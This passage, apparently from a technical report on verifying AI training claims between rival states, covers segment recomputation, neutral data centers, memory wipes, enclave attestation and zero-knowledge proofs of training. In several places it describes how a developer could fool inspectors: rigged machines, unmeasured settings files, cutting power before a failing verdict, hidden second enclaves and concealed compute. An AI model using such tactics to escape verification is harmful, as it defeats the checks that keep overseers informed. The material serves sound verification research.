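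| Rounding log | Training an image classifier (23 million weights), fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million) | A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | 20–40% for the developer, 30–70% for the checker |
| RepOps | Training DistilBERT (66 million) | T4 | 258% |
| RepOps | Training DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| RepOps | Training Llama (1 billion) | T4 | 374% |
| RepOps | Training Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
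| RepOps | Fine-tuning Llama (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

The extra time applies to the original run as well as the repeated pieces, because the developer must use the same method from the start. At 67%, the lowest overhead measured for training with RepOps, the run in the example would take 112 days instead of 67. Larger matrices reduce the overhead, so it might be lower for a very large model, but nobody has measured one. RepOps runs on one GPU at a time and supports only 32-bit numbers, while large developers also train at lower precision to save memory. Srivastava and colleagues likewise leave training across many GPUs, such as the 16,384 in the example, to future work.

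### Settling a disagreement

Some mismatches will have innocent causes. Meta's run suffered from silent data corruption, and if nobody noticed an instance of it, re-running that segment would not reproduce the recorded result. The developer will want to contest such a mismatch, and the inspector will want to know whether the objection is genuine.

Verde, by Arun and colleagues, includes a procedure for this, designed for a client who gives the same training job to two companies and receives different results. Each company saves, for instance, 20 checkpoints and sends their hashes to a referee, who finds the first pair that differs. The companies then rerun the twentieth of the job that ends at that checkpoint, saving 20 new checkpoints, and repeat the process until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single update. The repeated training is less than 6% of the job, or about 1% with 100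 checkpoints at each stage.

The companies then list every operation in the disputed update, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs. Sometimes the hashes alone show which company is wrong, for example if one used a weight that was not in the agreed checkpoint. Otherwise the referee repeats that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. The client gets the right result as long as at least one company is honest.

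In an inspection, the neutral data center would take the place of the second company. The disputed data could shrink from 2.4 TB of weights to tens of megabytes, which each side could check on simple equipment it trusts. That data would still contain some of the developer's secrets, so the check would have to happen inside the facility. The procedure identifies which operation was wrong, but not why. One faulty result among a thousand genuine updates suggests a bad chip, so an inspector could ask for more samples before accusing anyone.

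Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in the method. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* presents the method as a service for clients who outsource training because they lack the hardware. Those clients already have the data and may see the model, so the service does not have to solve the secrecy problem that an inspector faces.

### What makes a data center neutral

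Nobody has built a facility that two rival governments would both trust with these secrets. Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order" and include it among the projects that have to start early. Baker and colleagues describe small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, and list building them as an open problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes combining a data center that both sides have verified with special-purpose monitoring hardware in the developers' own buildings, and concludes that this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

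Each side has reason to distrust machines supplied by the other. A rigged computer could report a match every time, or keep a copy of the weights. If the machines came from a third country, both sides would have to trust that country instead. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the same work on different kinds of machines, cut off from the outside world, and comparing the answers. If one machine were rigged, its answers would differ from the others. Both sides would have to trust only analog components simple enough to inspect. This comparison requires different chips to produce exactly the same results, which researchers have so far achieved only for small models.

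Staff need as much attention as the machines. An operator alone in the room could copy a checkpoint onto a pocket-sized drive or replace the program that produces the verdict. The natural rule is to have people from both sides present whenever anyone opens the room, as in a joint inspection of a weapons site, and to have both sides read the program before its first use. They also need to agree on how to bring a checkpoint into the building and what to do afterwards with the drive that carried it.

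The developer also wants proof that its weights are gone when the work is finished. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, explains how a machine can prove that it has erased its memory. The developer sends the machine a short random seed, and the machine must fill its memory with values calculated from it. The developer then asks for values at random places and allows about a millisecond for each answer. Amodo's test processor can calculate 40,900 hashes in that time, but recalculating a discarded value would take at least 65,536. The machine can therefore answer in time only if the values fill its memory, which leaves no room for anything else.

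Wiping large machines with disks is slow because disks accept data slowly. Amodo estimates about 24 hours for a system built on Nvidia's GB200, which combines processors and GPUs, and 43 minutes for one tray of the same equipment without disks. It scaled up the first estimate from a test on a single drive, which took about 95 minutes for one terabyte, and the second from measurements on a server processor and an H200 GPU. Amodo has already corrected its wipe times once, after finding that it had left out a security requirement. A neutral data center could avoid most of the delay by using machines without disks and reading each checkpoint from drives that the developer supplies and takes away.

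Some memory will remain unwiped because the operating system and drivers need it. Amodo wants to keep this below 1 GB per system. That is about 0.1% of the size of the weights in the example, but it could easily hold the learning rate schedule or the training program.

### Prototypes

The most direct attempt to build such a system is also Amodo's. Its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot recomputation system that the firm is building on a rack of Nvidia H200s, the successor to the H100. The system combines network taps, which copy the traffic passing between machines, with a method called DiFR. The post reports no results yet.

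*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks inference, the work of answering users' questions, and does not repeat training. It compares the tokens a model produced with the predictions of a trusted copy that uses the same random numbers, allowing for small rounding differences so that larger departures stand out. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that DiFR could tell a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens of output, and that a second version, which compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, needed two tokens.

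Such a check helps an inspector of training account for the chip-hours that the declared run did not use. If a developer claims that its other GPUs were answering questions, the inspector can repeat a sample of the answers. Amodo combines this with memory wipes, which help show that the GPUs were not holding another program at the same time. Confirming a training segment also requires the gradients and weight updates, which none of these figures covers.

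Baker and colleagues also want tests that detect programs and data designed to fool partial repetition, since a match proves little if the program both sides agreed to repeat is itself deceptive. One project has begun to test for this kind of attack on a testbed of servers with H100s, operated by the startup Lucid Computing. Amodo reports that a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including the failures. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* treats recomputation as one possible source of evidence alongside power measurements, network data and signed reports from secure enclaves. The testbed is meant to establish which combinations withstand attack, and at what cost.

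## Running an agreed program in a secure enclave that returns only a verdict

Repeating segments of the run doesn't test the developer's claim about the exclusion list, because that requires searching all 15.6 trillion tokens for the listed works. The developer won't let the inspector read the data, and the inspector has no reason to believe a search that the developer ran alone. Instead, they can agree on a search program in advance and run it on the secret data inside a secure enclave, a sealed environment within a computer, which returns only a single signed answer.

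### Enclaves and attestation

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of every program on the machine. In an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that stay inside the chip and that no software can read. The machine's owner can still switch the enclave off or observe how often it reads and writes memory, but sees only encrypted data. According to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), Intel's early SGX enclaves held a single application, had little memory and needed specially written software, while newer versions from Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual machine, which can run ordinary software.

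The inspector also needs to know which program is inside. The chip supplies the evidence in the form of an attestation, which relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The chain of signatures starts with the chip maker:

1. The maker keeps a secret root key and publishes the matching public key.
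2. It builds a unique secret key into each chip and certifies that key with the root key.
3. The chip's key certifies another key, which signs the chip's reports.
4. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a protected register: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece).
5. On request, the chip signs a report with the register values, the version of its firmware and a short piece of data from the program.

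The inspector follows the certificates from the report back to the maker's public key, then compares the register values with those expected for the agreed program. Like the hash chain in a training record, the register reveals a change to any piece of software. Without the certificates, as Gloria Z points out, the inspector would know only that some key had signed a hash.

### Agreeing on the program

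Suppose the exclusion list contains 1,000 books totaling 100 million tokens. The search program stores a fingerprint (a short hash) of every passage of 50 consecutive tokens in those books, which makes about 100 million fingerprints. It then moves through the training data one token at a time and checks whether the fingerprint of the latest 50 tokens matches a stored one. Many texts legitimately quote a famous line, so the two sides also agree on how many matches to tolerate. If the program finds more than that, the verdict is "fail".

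Both sides read the source code. The developer looks for any route by which data could leave the enclave, and the inspector looks for ways the program could report "pass" regardless of the data. They must also catch unintentional errors. For example, the program compares 15.6 trillion passages with 100 million stored values, so 64-bit fingerprints would produce about 85 matches by chance. With 128-bit fingerprints, the chance of even one accidental match is below one in 100 quadrillion, and the stored values take up only 1.6 GB.

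An enclave's hardware does not detect mistakes in the program that the reviewers missed. If the program sends its data to another server, the developer's secrets leak even though the encryption works. To reduce this risk, engineers remove everything the program doesn't need from the operating system, such as remote login and tools for installing software. Before any secrets are involved, the two sides can also test the program on made-up data, some of it with planted passages from the listed books.

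A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and the chip's hash covers those instructions, not the text that the reviewers read. Each side therefore compiles the reviewed source on its own machines and compares the hashes. Even an innocent difference, such as a newer software library or a timestamp in the file, changes the hash, so both sides must fix every input to the build in advance. Gloria Z writes that fully reproducible builds are still unusual and that many companies rely on a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions instead. Two rival governments would be unlikely to accept this, because both would have to trust another company.

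Reproducible builds are possible for fairly large software. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI programs in enclaves, says two independent builds of one of its software packages matched across 5,948 files, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. If the builds don't match, the two sides can compare them file by file to find the difference.

### Starting the program and checking the report

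The chip measures the program as it loads, but software often takes instructions from outside the measured files, such as command-line options or a separate settings file. If the search program read the permitted number of matches from an unmeasured file, the developer could set it to a billion, and every hash in the report would still be correct. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasized them in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave system. The remedy is to put the settings in the measured files and have the first program that runs enforce them. Reviewers have to check for this in the code, because the attestation doesn't reveal such gaps.

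The measurement also covers only startup, so an attacker who took over the operating system later could replace the search program without changing the register values. This is another reason to keep the operating system small.

The inspector sends the enclave a fresh random number, which the chip includes in its report, so the developer can't reuse an old report. The report also includes the firmware version, which shows whether the chip is missing a fix for a known weakness. The program creates a new pair of keys in the enclave and puts the public key in the report, so both sides know that only this enclave can read what they encrypt with that key.

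Someone who has extracted a chip's secret key can sign a report for any program on any machine. The signature will be valid, so the fraudulent report will pass every check at this stage.

### Releasing the data and getting a verdict

The batches stay encrypted on the developer's disks until the report matches. The developer then encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, the standard that Help Net Security describes, automates this step for model weights. A key broker sends a single-use challenge, checks the certificates and signatures of the processor and, where required, the GPU, and confirms that none have been revoked. It releases the key only if everything matches. Releasing the key before the checks finish would expose the data to an unverified machine.

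The program hashes each block of batches and checks it against the commitment in the training record, because otherwise the developer could supply clean data that it never trained on. It also hashes the exclusion list, since an empty list would always produce a pass. At four bytes per token, the batches take up about 62 TB, which the program can read in pieces. If one processor core can look up ten million passages a second, a 64-core server needs about seven hours for the search.

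A developer who owns the machine can still cut its power. Restarting the program doesn't change the result, because it finds the same matches each time, but the developer could stop the machine whenever a "fail" seemed likely and blame a crash. If an agreed number of attempts produce no verdict, the inspector therefore has to treat the check as failed.

The program sends one message of fixed length, signed by the enclave. It contains the inspector's random number, the commitment to the batches, the hash of the list and the word "pass" or "fail". The program must not release an error log or a count of matches, as either could reveal what the data contains. It can hide how long the search took by answering at a fixed time. An inspector who could repeat the search with many different lists would gradually learn what was in the data, so the two sides must also limit the number of runs.

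Afterwards the enclave shuts down and loses its memory, including its keys. Nobody can read the encrypted files on the disk without the developer's key. A new run should start with empty memory and a new public key. If the old public key appears in a later report, the inspector knows the enclave never restarted.

A "pass" means that the committed batches contain no more than the permitted number of matching passages. The inspector still has to repeat segments of the run to establish that the developer trained the model on those batches. The verdict also doesn't cover anything else on the same machine. Gloria Z notes that the software dividing a server into virtual machines could start another enclave next to the approved one, and that neither could see the other. A second enclave wouldn't affect the search for matching passages, but it could undermine the claim about the size of the run.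 If a data center had 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second, and hid 1% of their work, the hidden work would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 116 days. Attestations from approved programs cannot rule this out, so the inspector still has to account for the chip-hours.

### Joining the processor and the GPU

The text search needs only an ordinary processor, but repeating a training segment needs GPUs. These are separate chips with their own memory, so protecting the processor alone is not enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes several ways to protect GPUs as well. Some GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have their own enclaves. Engineers can attach a GPU without one to the processor's enclave as an extension.

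A GPU with its own enclave can receive data in two ways. The developer can release the decryption key to the GPU alone, so that the CPU only passes on encrypted data and doesn't need an enclave. Alternatively, the CPU's enclave can decrypt the data and encrypt it again with a key it shares with the GPU before sending it. Nvidia's systems generally use enclaves on both the CPU and the GPU, and the software that controls the GPU runs inside the CPU's enclave. They treat the connections between chips, including the fast links between GPUs, as unsafe and encrypt everything that crosses them. Nvidia also disables detailed timers and profiling tools on GPUs in this mode because they could reveal what is in memory.

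The GPU signs its own report, with certificates that lead back to Nvidia. A start-up program in the processor's enclave can collect this report and include it with the processor's report. An inspector who looked only at the processor's report could not tell whether the GPU was protected.

### What the protection costs

Encryption barely slows the calculations inside a GPU, and the slowdown comes from moving data between chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, using one server with eight B200s, which are from the generation after the H100.

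| Job | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, unmodified software, 8 billion weights | 1 | 34–39% |
| Answering questions, adapted software, 72 billion weights | 1 | under 1% |
| Answering questions, 229 billion weights | 4 | 1.5% |
| Answering questions, 229 billion weights | 8 | about 3% |
| Training, 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| Training, 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |
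| Training, mixture of experts, 43 billion weights | 8 | 11% |

The large difference between the first two rows comes from software. After producing each token, the GPU sends it back to the processor, normally while calculating the next one. With the protection on, unmodified software leaves the GPU idle until the copy finishes. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which removed nearly all of the delay. The slowdown also depends on answer length. With eight GPUs and the 229-billion-weight model, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048, because the encrypted exchange between GPUs causes the most delay while the model reads the question.

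Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but their figures for answering questions are consistent with earlier ones. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured an overhead of less than 7% on H100s for most questions, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Zhu and Yin also work for a vendor, Phala Network.

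Training has more overhead because the GPUs have to exchange their results at every step. In one common arrangement, each GPU has a full copy of the model and processes different text. The GPUs then add up their gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change, by passing portions around a ring. With n GPUs this takes 2 × (n − 1) rounds, or six for four GPUs. In every round, each GPU encrypts what it sends, decrypts what it receives and checks that nobody has altered it.

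*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found much larger slowdowns with this arrangement. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. The training software sent gradients in many small chunks, which normally saves time but here made the GPUs repeat the security work for every chunk. Larger chunks reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times. Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption between GPUs, whereas Asad and Grunseid used the encryption built into Nvidia's newer chips, so their result is the better guide to current hardware. It would be more convincing if researchers without a commercial stake repeated it.

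Both experiments used a single server. A 13% slowdown would lengthen the example run from 67 days to 76, but its 16,384 GPUs would fill about 2,000 servers of this size, which would have to exchange data over a network. Asad and Grunseid point out that a protected B200 can't send data straight to the network. The data has to pass through the processors at both ends, over a connection that carried at most about 10 GB per second for each GPU in their tests, while a 400-gigabit network link carries 50 GB per second. A planned industry standard would let GPUs and network cards exchange protected data directly, but it needs hardware and drivers that this generation of equipment lacks. Nobody has shown that doing an entire large training run in enclaves is practical. Using them for checks is much more realistic, because the text search fits on one server and the inspector can repeat short segments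 on a small cluster.

### Systems built so far

The most complete published design for this kind of inspection, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), tests finished models. It is meant for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other: the developer wants to hide the weights, and the auditor wants to hide the test questions so that nobody can train a model to pass. An enclave creates a key pair and publishes an attestation, which each side checks before sending its secret material in encrypted form. The test code then runs in a sandbox, a closed-off compartment within the enclave, so that malicious code from either side can't alter the measurements. The test produces one overall score, and the enclave signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log, and anyone who later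 uses the model can ask for evidence that it is the one the auditor tested.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on enclaves from Amazon's cloud service, which at the time had no GPUs. It ran a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, and answered 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 2.04 for the same number of processor cores without an enclave and 202 for a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, which matches its price for processor cores without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, and the newer measurements suggest that GPU enclaves would remove nearly all of it. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, had already used enclaves to evaluate a model in a 2023 pilot, which Schnabl and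 colleagues considered too specialized and hard to reproduce.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the data claim. It uses a set of small programs that run in an Intel SGX enclave, each of which measures one property and signs the result. One program reports the proportions of groups in a training set, such as men and women. Another trains a model and ties the finished weights to the hashes of the data and settings. Both signed results contain the hash of the same data, so an inspector can combine them and conclude that the model was trained on data with the reported proportions. The program that measures the data is an ordinary Python script, so replacing it with a text search would be straightforward.

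Laminator added between 0.36% and 2.05% to the time needed to measure the proportions, and at most 0.32% to training time. These figures exclude any slowdown from the enclave itself, because Duddu and colleagues ran the jobs in an enclave both with and without Laminator. Their models had between 12,000 and 15 million weights and ran without GPUs, and the largest data set was 100 MB. Signing a statement took about 17 to 32 milliseconds regardless of job size, but hashing time grows with the size of the data. Laminator hashed 49.5 MB of film reviews in 96 milliseconds. At that speed, one core would take about 34 hours to hash the 62 TB in the example, and 64 cores would take about half an hour.

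Laminator links the data to the model by training inside the enclave. The developer in the example can't copy this part of the method because a model with 405 billion weights is too large to train there. The hash chain and the repeated segments have to provide that link instead.

Companies are working on the problem too. Lucid Computing writes software that runs in enclaves on AI chips. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, the software can confirm whether a chip is running a particular model or being used for training, and returns only yes or no. The article gives no error rates and describes no attempts to deceive the software. OPAQUE says it has tested its key release on an H100 and on Intel and AMD servers. The public test suite for its standard has 91 cases, but they use artificial certificates and skip the GPU's signatures,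 so passing them shows that the software's logic works but not that a particular machine is secure.

### Whose chips, and who can reach them

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip and the chip maker's keys. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. A Chinese inspector would have to trust them not to sign a false report, even under pressure from the US government, and a Chinese developer would have to trust them not to have left a backdoor in the enclave. Free Times reports that China is sceptical of Western verification technology, citing a 2025 dispute over US lawmakers' suggestion that it should be possible to track AI chips and disable them remotely.

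The other problem is that the machine's owner may tamper with it. Cloud companies developed enclaves for customers who distrust the operator's software, and rely on guards and locked cages to stop employees tampering with the machines. In a treaty inspection, the owner may be a state with its own laboratories and plenty of time. People with physical access to a machine have already defeated the guarantees of current enclaves. Scher and Thiergart, who suggest using enclaves to test another country's models, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state.

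The objection is weaker when a domestic regulator checks a company, because both usually accept the same chip makers and a company that forged an attestation would risk prosecution. Between rival states, an enclave isn't enough on its own. They could also guard the site, use hardware from both sides, or develop chips that both can examine.

To guard the site, the parties can put the machine in a neutral data center like those already proposed for repeating training segments. The site protects the hardware, and the enclave protects the data from the staff who run the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND security levels that similarly combine the two. For the models that would be most dangerous to lose, these levels call for an enclave protected against physical attack, with code that people have audited in advance. If the parties trust the site completely, the enclave adds less, though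 it still gives them a signed record of which program ran.

The two sides could run the search on one machine from each bloc and compare the verdicts, as already proposed for repeated training. A text search suits this method better than training does, because it uses whole numbers and gives the same answer on any correct chip. A cheating developer would have to corrupt both machines, but a thief would need to break into only one, because each holds all the data. Schnabl and colleagues make the same point about their audit, where using enclaves from several makers makes the result more reliable but the secrets less safe. The two sides would therefore have to keep both machines off any network and let out only the verdict.

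Open designs address the distrust of manufacturers more directly. For the processors and enclosures of FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), Aarne and Petrie suggest starting from existing open projects, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for security chips, and having international experts examine every design choice. Publishing a design may not be enough, because a subtle weakness can go unnoticed through years of scrutiny. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They therefore also consider a new design that rival states would develop together, justifying each choice to one another.

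The physical enclosure is harder to verify than the processor's logic. Each bloc could build the enclosures for the chips the other bloc uses, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each bloc build the other's guarding processors, since one bloc could hide a flaw that let it shut down the other's chips.

Inspectors would also have to confirm that factories built the devices as designed. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and representatives of each bloc in the factory, tests by someone other than the manufacturer, and detailed examination of one finished device in every 1,000, chosen at random. By the same formula as for sampled training segments, the chance of finding at least one corrupted device is 63% if there are 1,000 of them and 95% if there are 3,000. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a state that wants to hide a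 large training run, which needs thousands of corrupted chips. But stealing a model may take only one corrupted device, which the sample would miss 999 times out of 1,000. Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to customers at random, to make it harder to place a corrupted device with a chosen target.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Gloria Z is optimistic about open hardware but considers the secret keys the hardest part, because whoever creates or certifies them could sign reports for chips that don't exist. A chip could instead derive its key from tiny manufacturing irregularities, so the factory would never need to store a copy, but someone would still have to certify that the chip was genuine.

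## Proving the training steps in zero knowledge

An enclave's report depends on the chip maker's keys. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker, because both sides can examine the mathematics behind it. The developer trains on its own machines and gives the inspector a proof file. The inspector checks the file with a small public program, which accepts or rejects it.

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) require such a file to prove that the developer holds a model matching one commitment and a data set matching another, and that a stated training algorithm turns the data into the model. The inspector receives the two commitments and the details of the algorithm, but neither the weights nor the data.

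A proof that covers every training step rules out deviations that sampling could miss. A developer who trained on seven unrecorded batches could not produce such a proof without breaking the cryptography.

A proof labeled "zero knowledge" may not keep anything secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that blockchain developers often say "ZK" when they mean only that a proof is short. An inspection needs a proof that also hides the weights and data.

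### Turning a training step into equations

Most proof systems work in a finite field, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. Any result outside that range is replaced by its remainder after division by p. The developer writes the training step as a long list of small equations, called constraints, and fills in every intermediate number. The proof shows that the developer knows secret numbers, called the witness, that satisfy all the constraints.

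Multiplying a weight w by an input x takes one constraint, w × x = z. Division takes more work because the result needs rounding. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe a system called ZkAudit that handles it with a remainder. To divide a by c and round to the nearest whole number b, the developer supplies a remainder r and proves that

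2a + c = 2c × b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 17 divided by 5, the left side is 39, which equals 10 × 3 + 9, so b is 3. A developer who claimed 4 would need a remainder of −1, which the rule forbids.

Checking the size of r requires a lookup table, because numbers that wrap around have no natural order. The table lists the permitted values, and the proof shows that r is one of them. Tables also handle functions that are hard to express with additions and multiplications, such as the activation function, a fixed curve that language models apply to many of their intermediate numbers. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a public table can list the curve's output for each one. The developer then proves that each input and its output appear together in a row of the table.

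The backward pass uses mostly the same operations as the forward pass, and the largest are again matrix products. The optimizer adds square roots and divisions. Proving training is still much harder than proving that a finished model gave a certain answer, because the proof must cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for every step.

### Sumcheck on a small matrix product

Matrix products account for nearly all the arithmetic in a language model. Multiplying two square matrices with 16,384 rows, the width of the model in the example, takes 4.4 trillion multiplications. Writing a constraint for each would be hopeless. The sumcheck protocol avoids this, as an example with two rows shows. The developer claims that A × B = C, where

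| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Row 1 | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The two sides first treat each matrix as a formula that returns its entries. With rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives the entry of A in row x and column y. Likewise, B(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z and C(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz. The formulas also accept numbers other than 0 and 1. If the product is correct, the following holds for every x and z:

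C(x, z) = A(x, 0) × B(0, z) + A(x, 1) × B(1, z)

The check then goes as follows:

1. The inspector picks random values, say x = 3 and z = 5. The formula for C gives 166, so the developer has to show that the right side is also 166.
2. The developer sends the formula g(y) = A(3, y) × B(y, 5), which works out to 2y² + 24y + 70. The inspector checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166.
3. The inspector picks a random y, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 198.
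4. The developer reveals A(3, 4) = 11 and B(4, 5) = 18 and proves that these values match its commitments. The inspector checks that 11 × 18 = 198.

If the developer had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the last entry of C, the left side would be 181, and the true g would no longer add up to it. The developer would have to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random y reveals the false claim unless the inspector picks one of those two. In a field of about 2^128 numbers, the chance of that is less than one in 10^38.

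For matrices with 16,384 rows, the developer and inspector repeat steps 2 and 3 fourteen times, once for each binary digit of the index y. The developer's extra work grows with the number of entries, about 270 million per matrix, rather than with the 4.4 trillion multiplications needed to compute the matrix product. Real systems also mask the messages with random numbers, because g(y) and the revealed values would otherwise reveal information about the matrices. They usually replace the inspector's random choices with a hash of the messages so far, so the developer can prepare the whole proof alone.

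Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that this approach suits neural networks because they consist of layers. The GKR protocol, named after its inventors Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, reduces a claim about the last layer's output to a claim about the layer before, and repeats this step until it reaches the committed weights and data.

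### Joining the steps

Proving each update separately would leave the inspector with 1.15 million proofs to check. Recursion combines them into one. The developer first proves that update 1 is correct. For each later update, it proves that the new weights follow from the previous ones and that the checking program accepts the previous proof. This is possible because checking a proof is a calculation, which the developer can write as constraints. Each proof covers its own update and all earlier ones, so the inspector checks only the last proof.

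*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system built on this principle. Kaizen proves each update with a GKR-style protocol and folds that proof into the proof of the earlier updates. The developer doesn't have to decide the number of updates in advance, and the final proof is the same size regardless of that number. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that their recursion is 24 times faster than generic recursion and has 27 times less memory overhead.

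### The proof and the GPU do different arithmetic

Weights are fractions, so most of these systems store them as fixed-point numbers, multiplying each value by a scale factor and rounding it to a whole number. With a scale factor of 4,096, a weight of 0.0123 becomes 50. Multiplying two such numbers also multiplies their scale factors, so the developer has to divide and round after every multiplication and prove that it did so correctly. Garg and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons ordinary proof systems struggle with training.

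The rounding can ruin a calculation. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give an example from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. With a scale factor of 1,000, softmax must divide 500 and 1,000 by their sum, 1,500, and the correct answers are one third and two thirds. Dividing directly rounds these to 0 and 1. Scaling the sum down first rounds it from 1.5 to 2 and gives 250 and 500, which stand for 25% and 50%. Multiplying 500 and 1,000 by 1,000 before dividing gives the right result, about 333 and 667.

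GPUs use floating-point numbers instead, which round differently. A proof in fixed-point arithmetic therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU ran, and the resulting weights differ. One option is to train in fixed-point arithmetic, as ZkAudit does, so that the proven weights are the real ones, but this gives up the speed GPUs were designed for. In a test by Garg and colleagues, simple training that took about 1 second with ordinary numbers took 11.5 seconds in the field their proof needed, not counting the time to generate the proof.

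Alternatively, the developer can train normally and prove a fixed-point copy of the run. The hash of the copy's weights will not match that of the model the developer uses, and the two sets of weights may diverge over a million updates. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), consider this mismatch acceptable for checking a model's answers but not for checking its training, where the inspector wants to know which operations the GPUs performed.

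### What researchers have proved

| System | Training that it proved | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Logistic regression on 262,144 records | About 70 minutes for the whole run |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights | 15 minutes per update on 16 images |
| ZkAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, a small image classifier | 47.5 to 328 seconds per image |
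| VeriLoRA (2026) | Fine-tuning of OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds per update |

Garg and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple method that learns one weight for each feature of the data, on a 4 GB data set with 1,024 features per record. Training took about 1 second, and proving took about 4,200 times as long. The proof was less than 350 MB, including an estimated 140 MB or less for a preparatory phase that they did not time. Checking it took about 27 seconds. They report that an earlier attempt to prove a similarly simple model with an off-the-shelf method ran out of memory at 2,000 records.

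Their method has the developer simulate a calculation shared among several imaginary parties. The developer commits to what each party saw, and the inspector then examines some of them at random. This makes rounding efficient to prove, but the proofs are long, so Garg and colleagues use a more compact technique for the additions and multiplications. Checking the committed data took most of the 70 minutes, and the developer can reuse that part for another model trained on the same data.

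Kaizen's proof is much smaller, at 1.63 MB, and takes 130 milliseconds to check. Neither figure depends on the number of updates or the size of the data set.

A larger scale factor makes the numbers in ZkAudit more precise but slows proving, because it requires larger lookup tables. Proving training on one image took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of 4,096 and 328.3 seconds with one of 32,768. Each proof took about 10 milliseconds to check. The system also takes the training order from a public source of random numbers, so the developer can't choose a favorable order. One version relies on public parameters that more than 75 participants generated together, and is secure as long as at least one of them was honest. Another version needs no such setup.

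ZkAudit also lets the inspector ask questions about the same committed data and weights. The inspector sends a program, and the developer runs it and returns the result with a proof that it ran correctly. The developer in the example could in principle answer the exclusion-list question this way, using the text search that an enclave would otherwise run. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit as low as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier, but these models are tiny compared with the one in the example. They also note that ZkAudit reveals the architecture and does not protect against deliberately manipulated data.

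VeriLoRA comes closest to proving the training of a language model at useful scale. It proves LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it proves the forward pass, backward pass and update for one small batch on an A100 GPU. Pre-training changes all the weights, and the developer would have to prove every change.

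### Scaling Kaizen to the example

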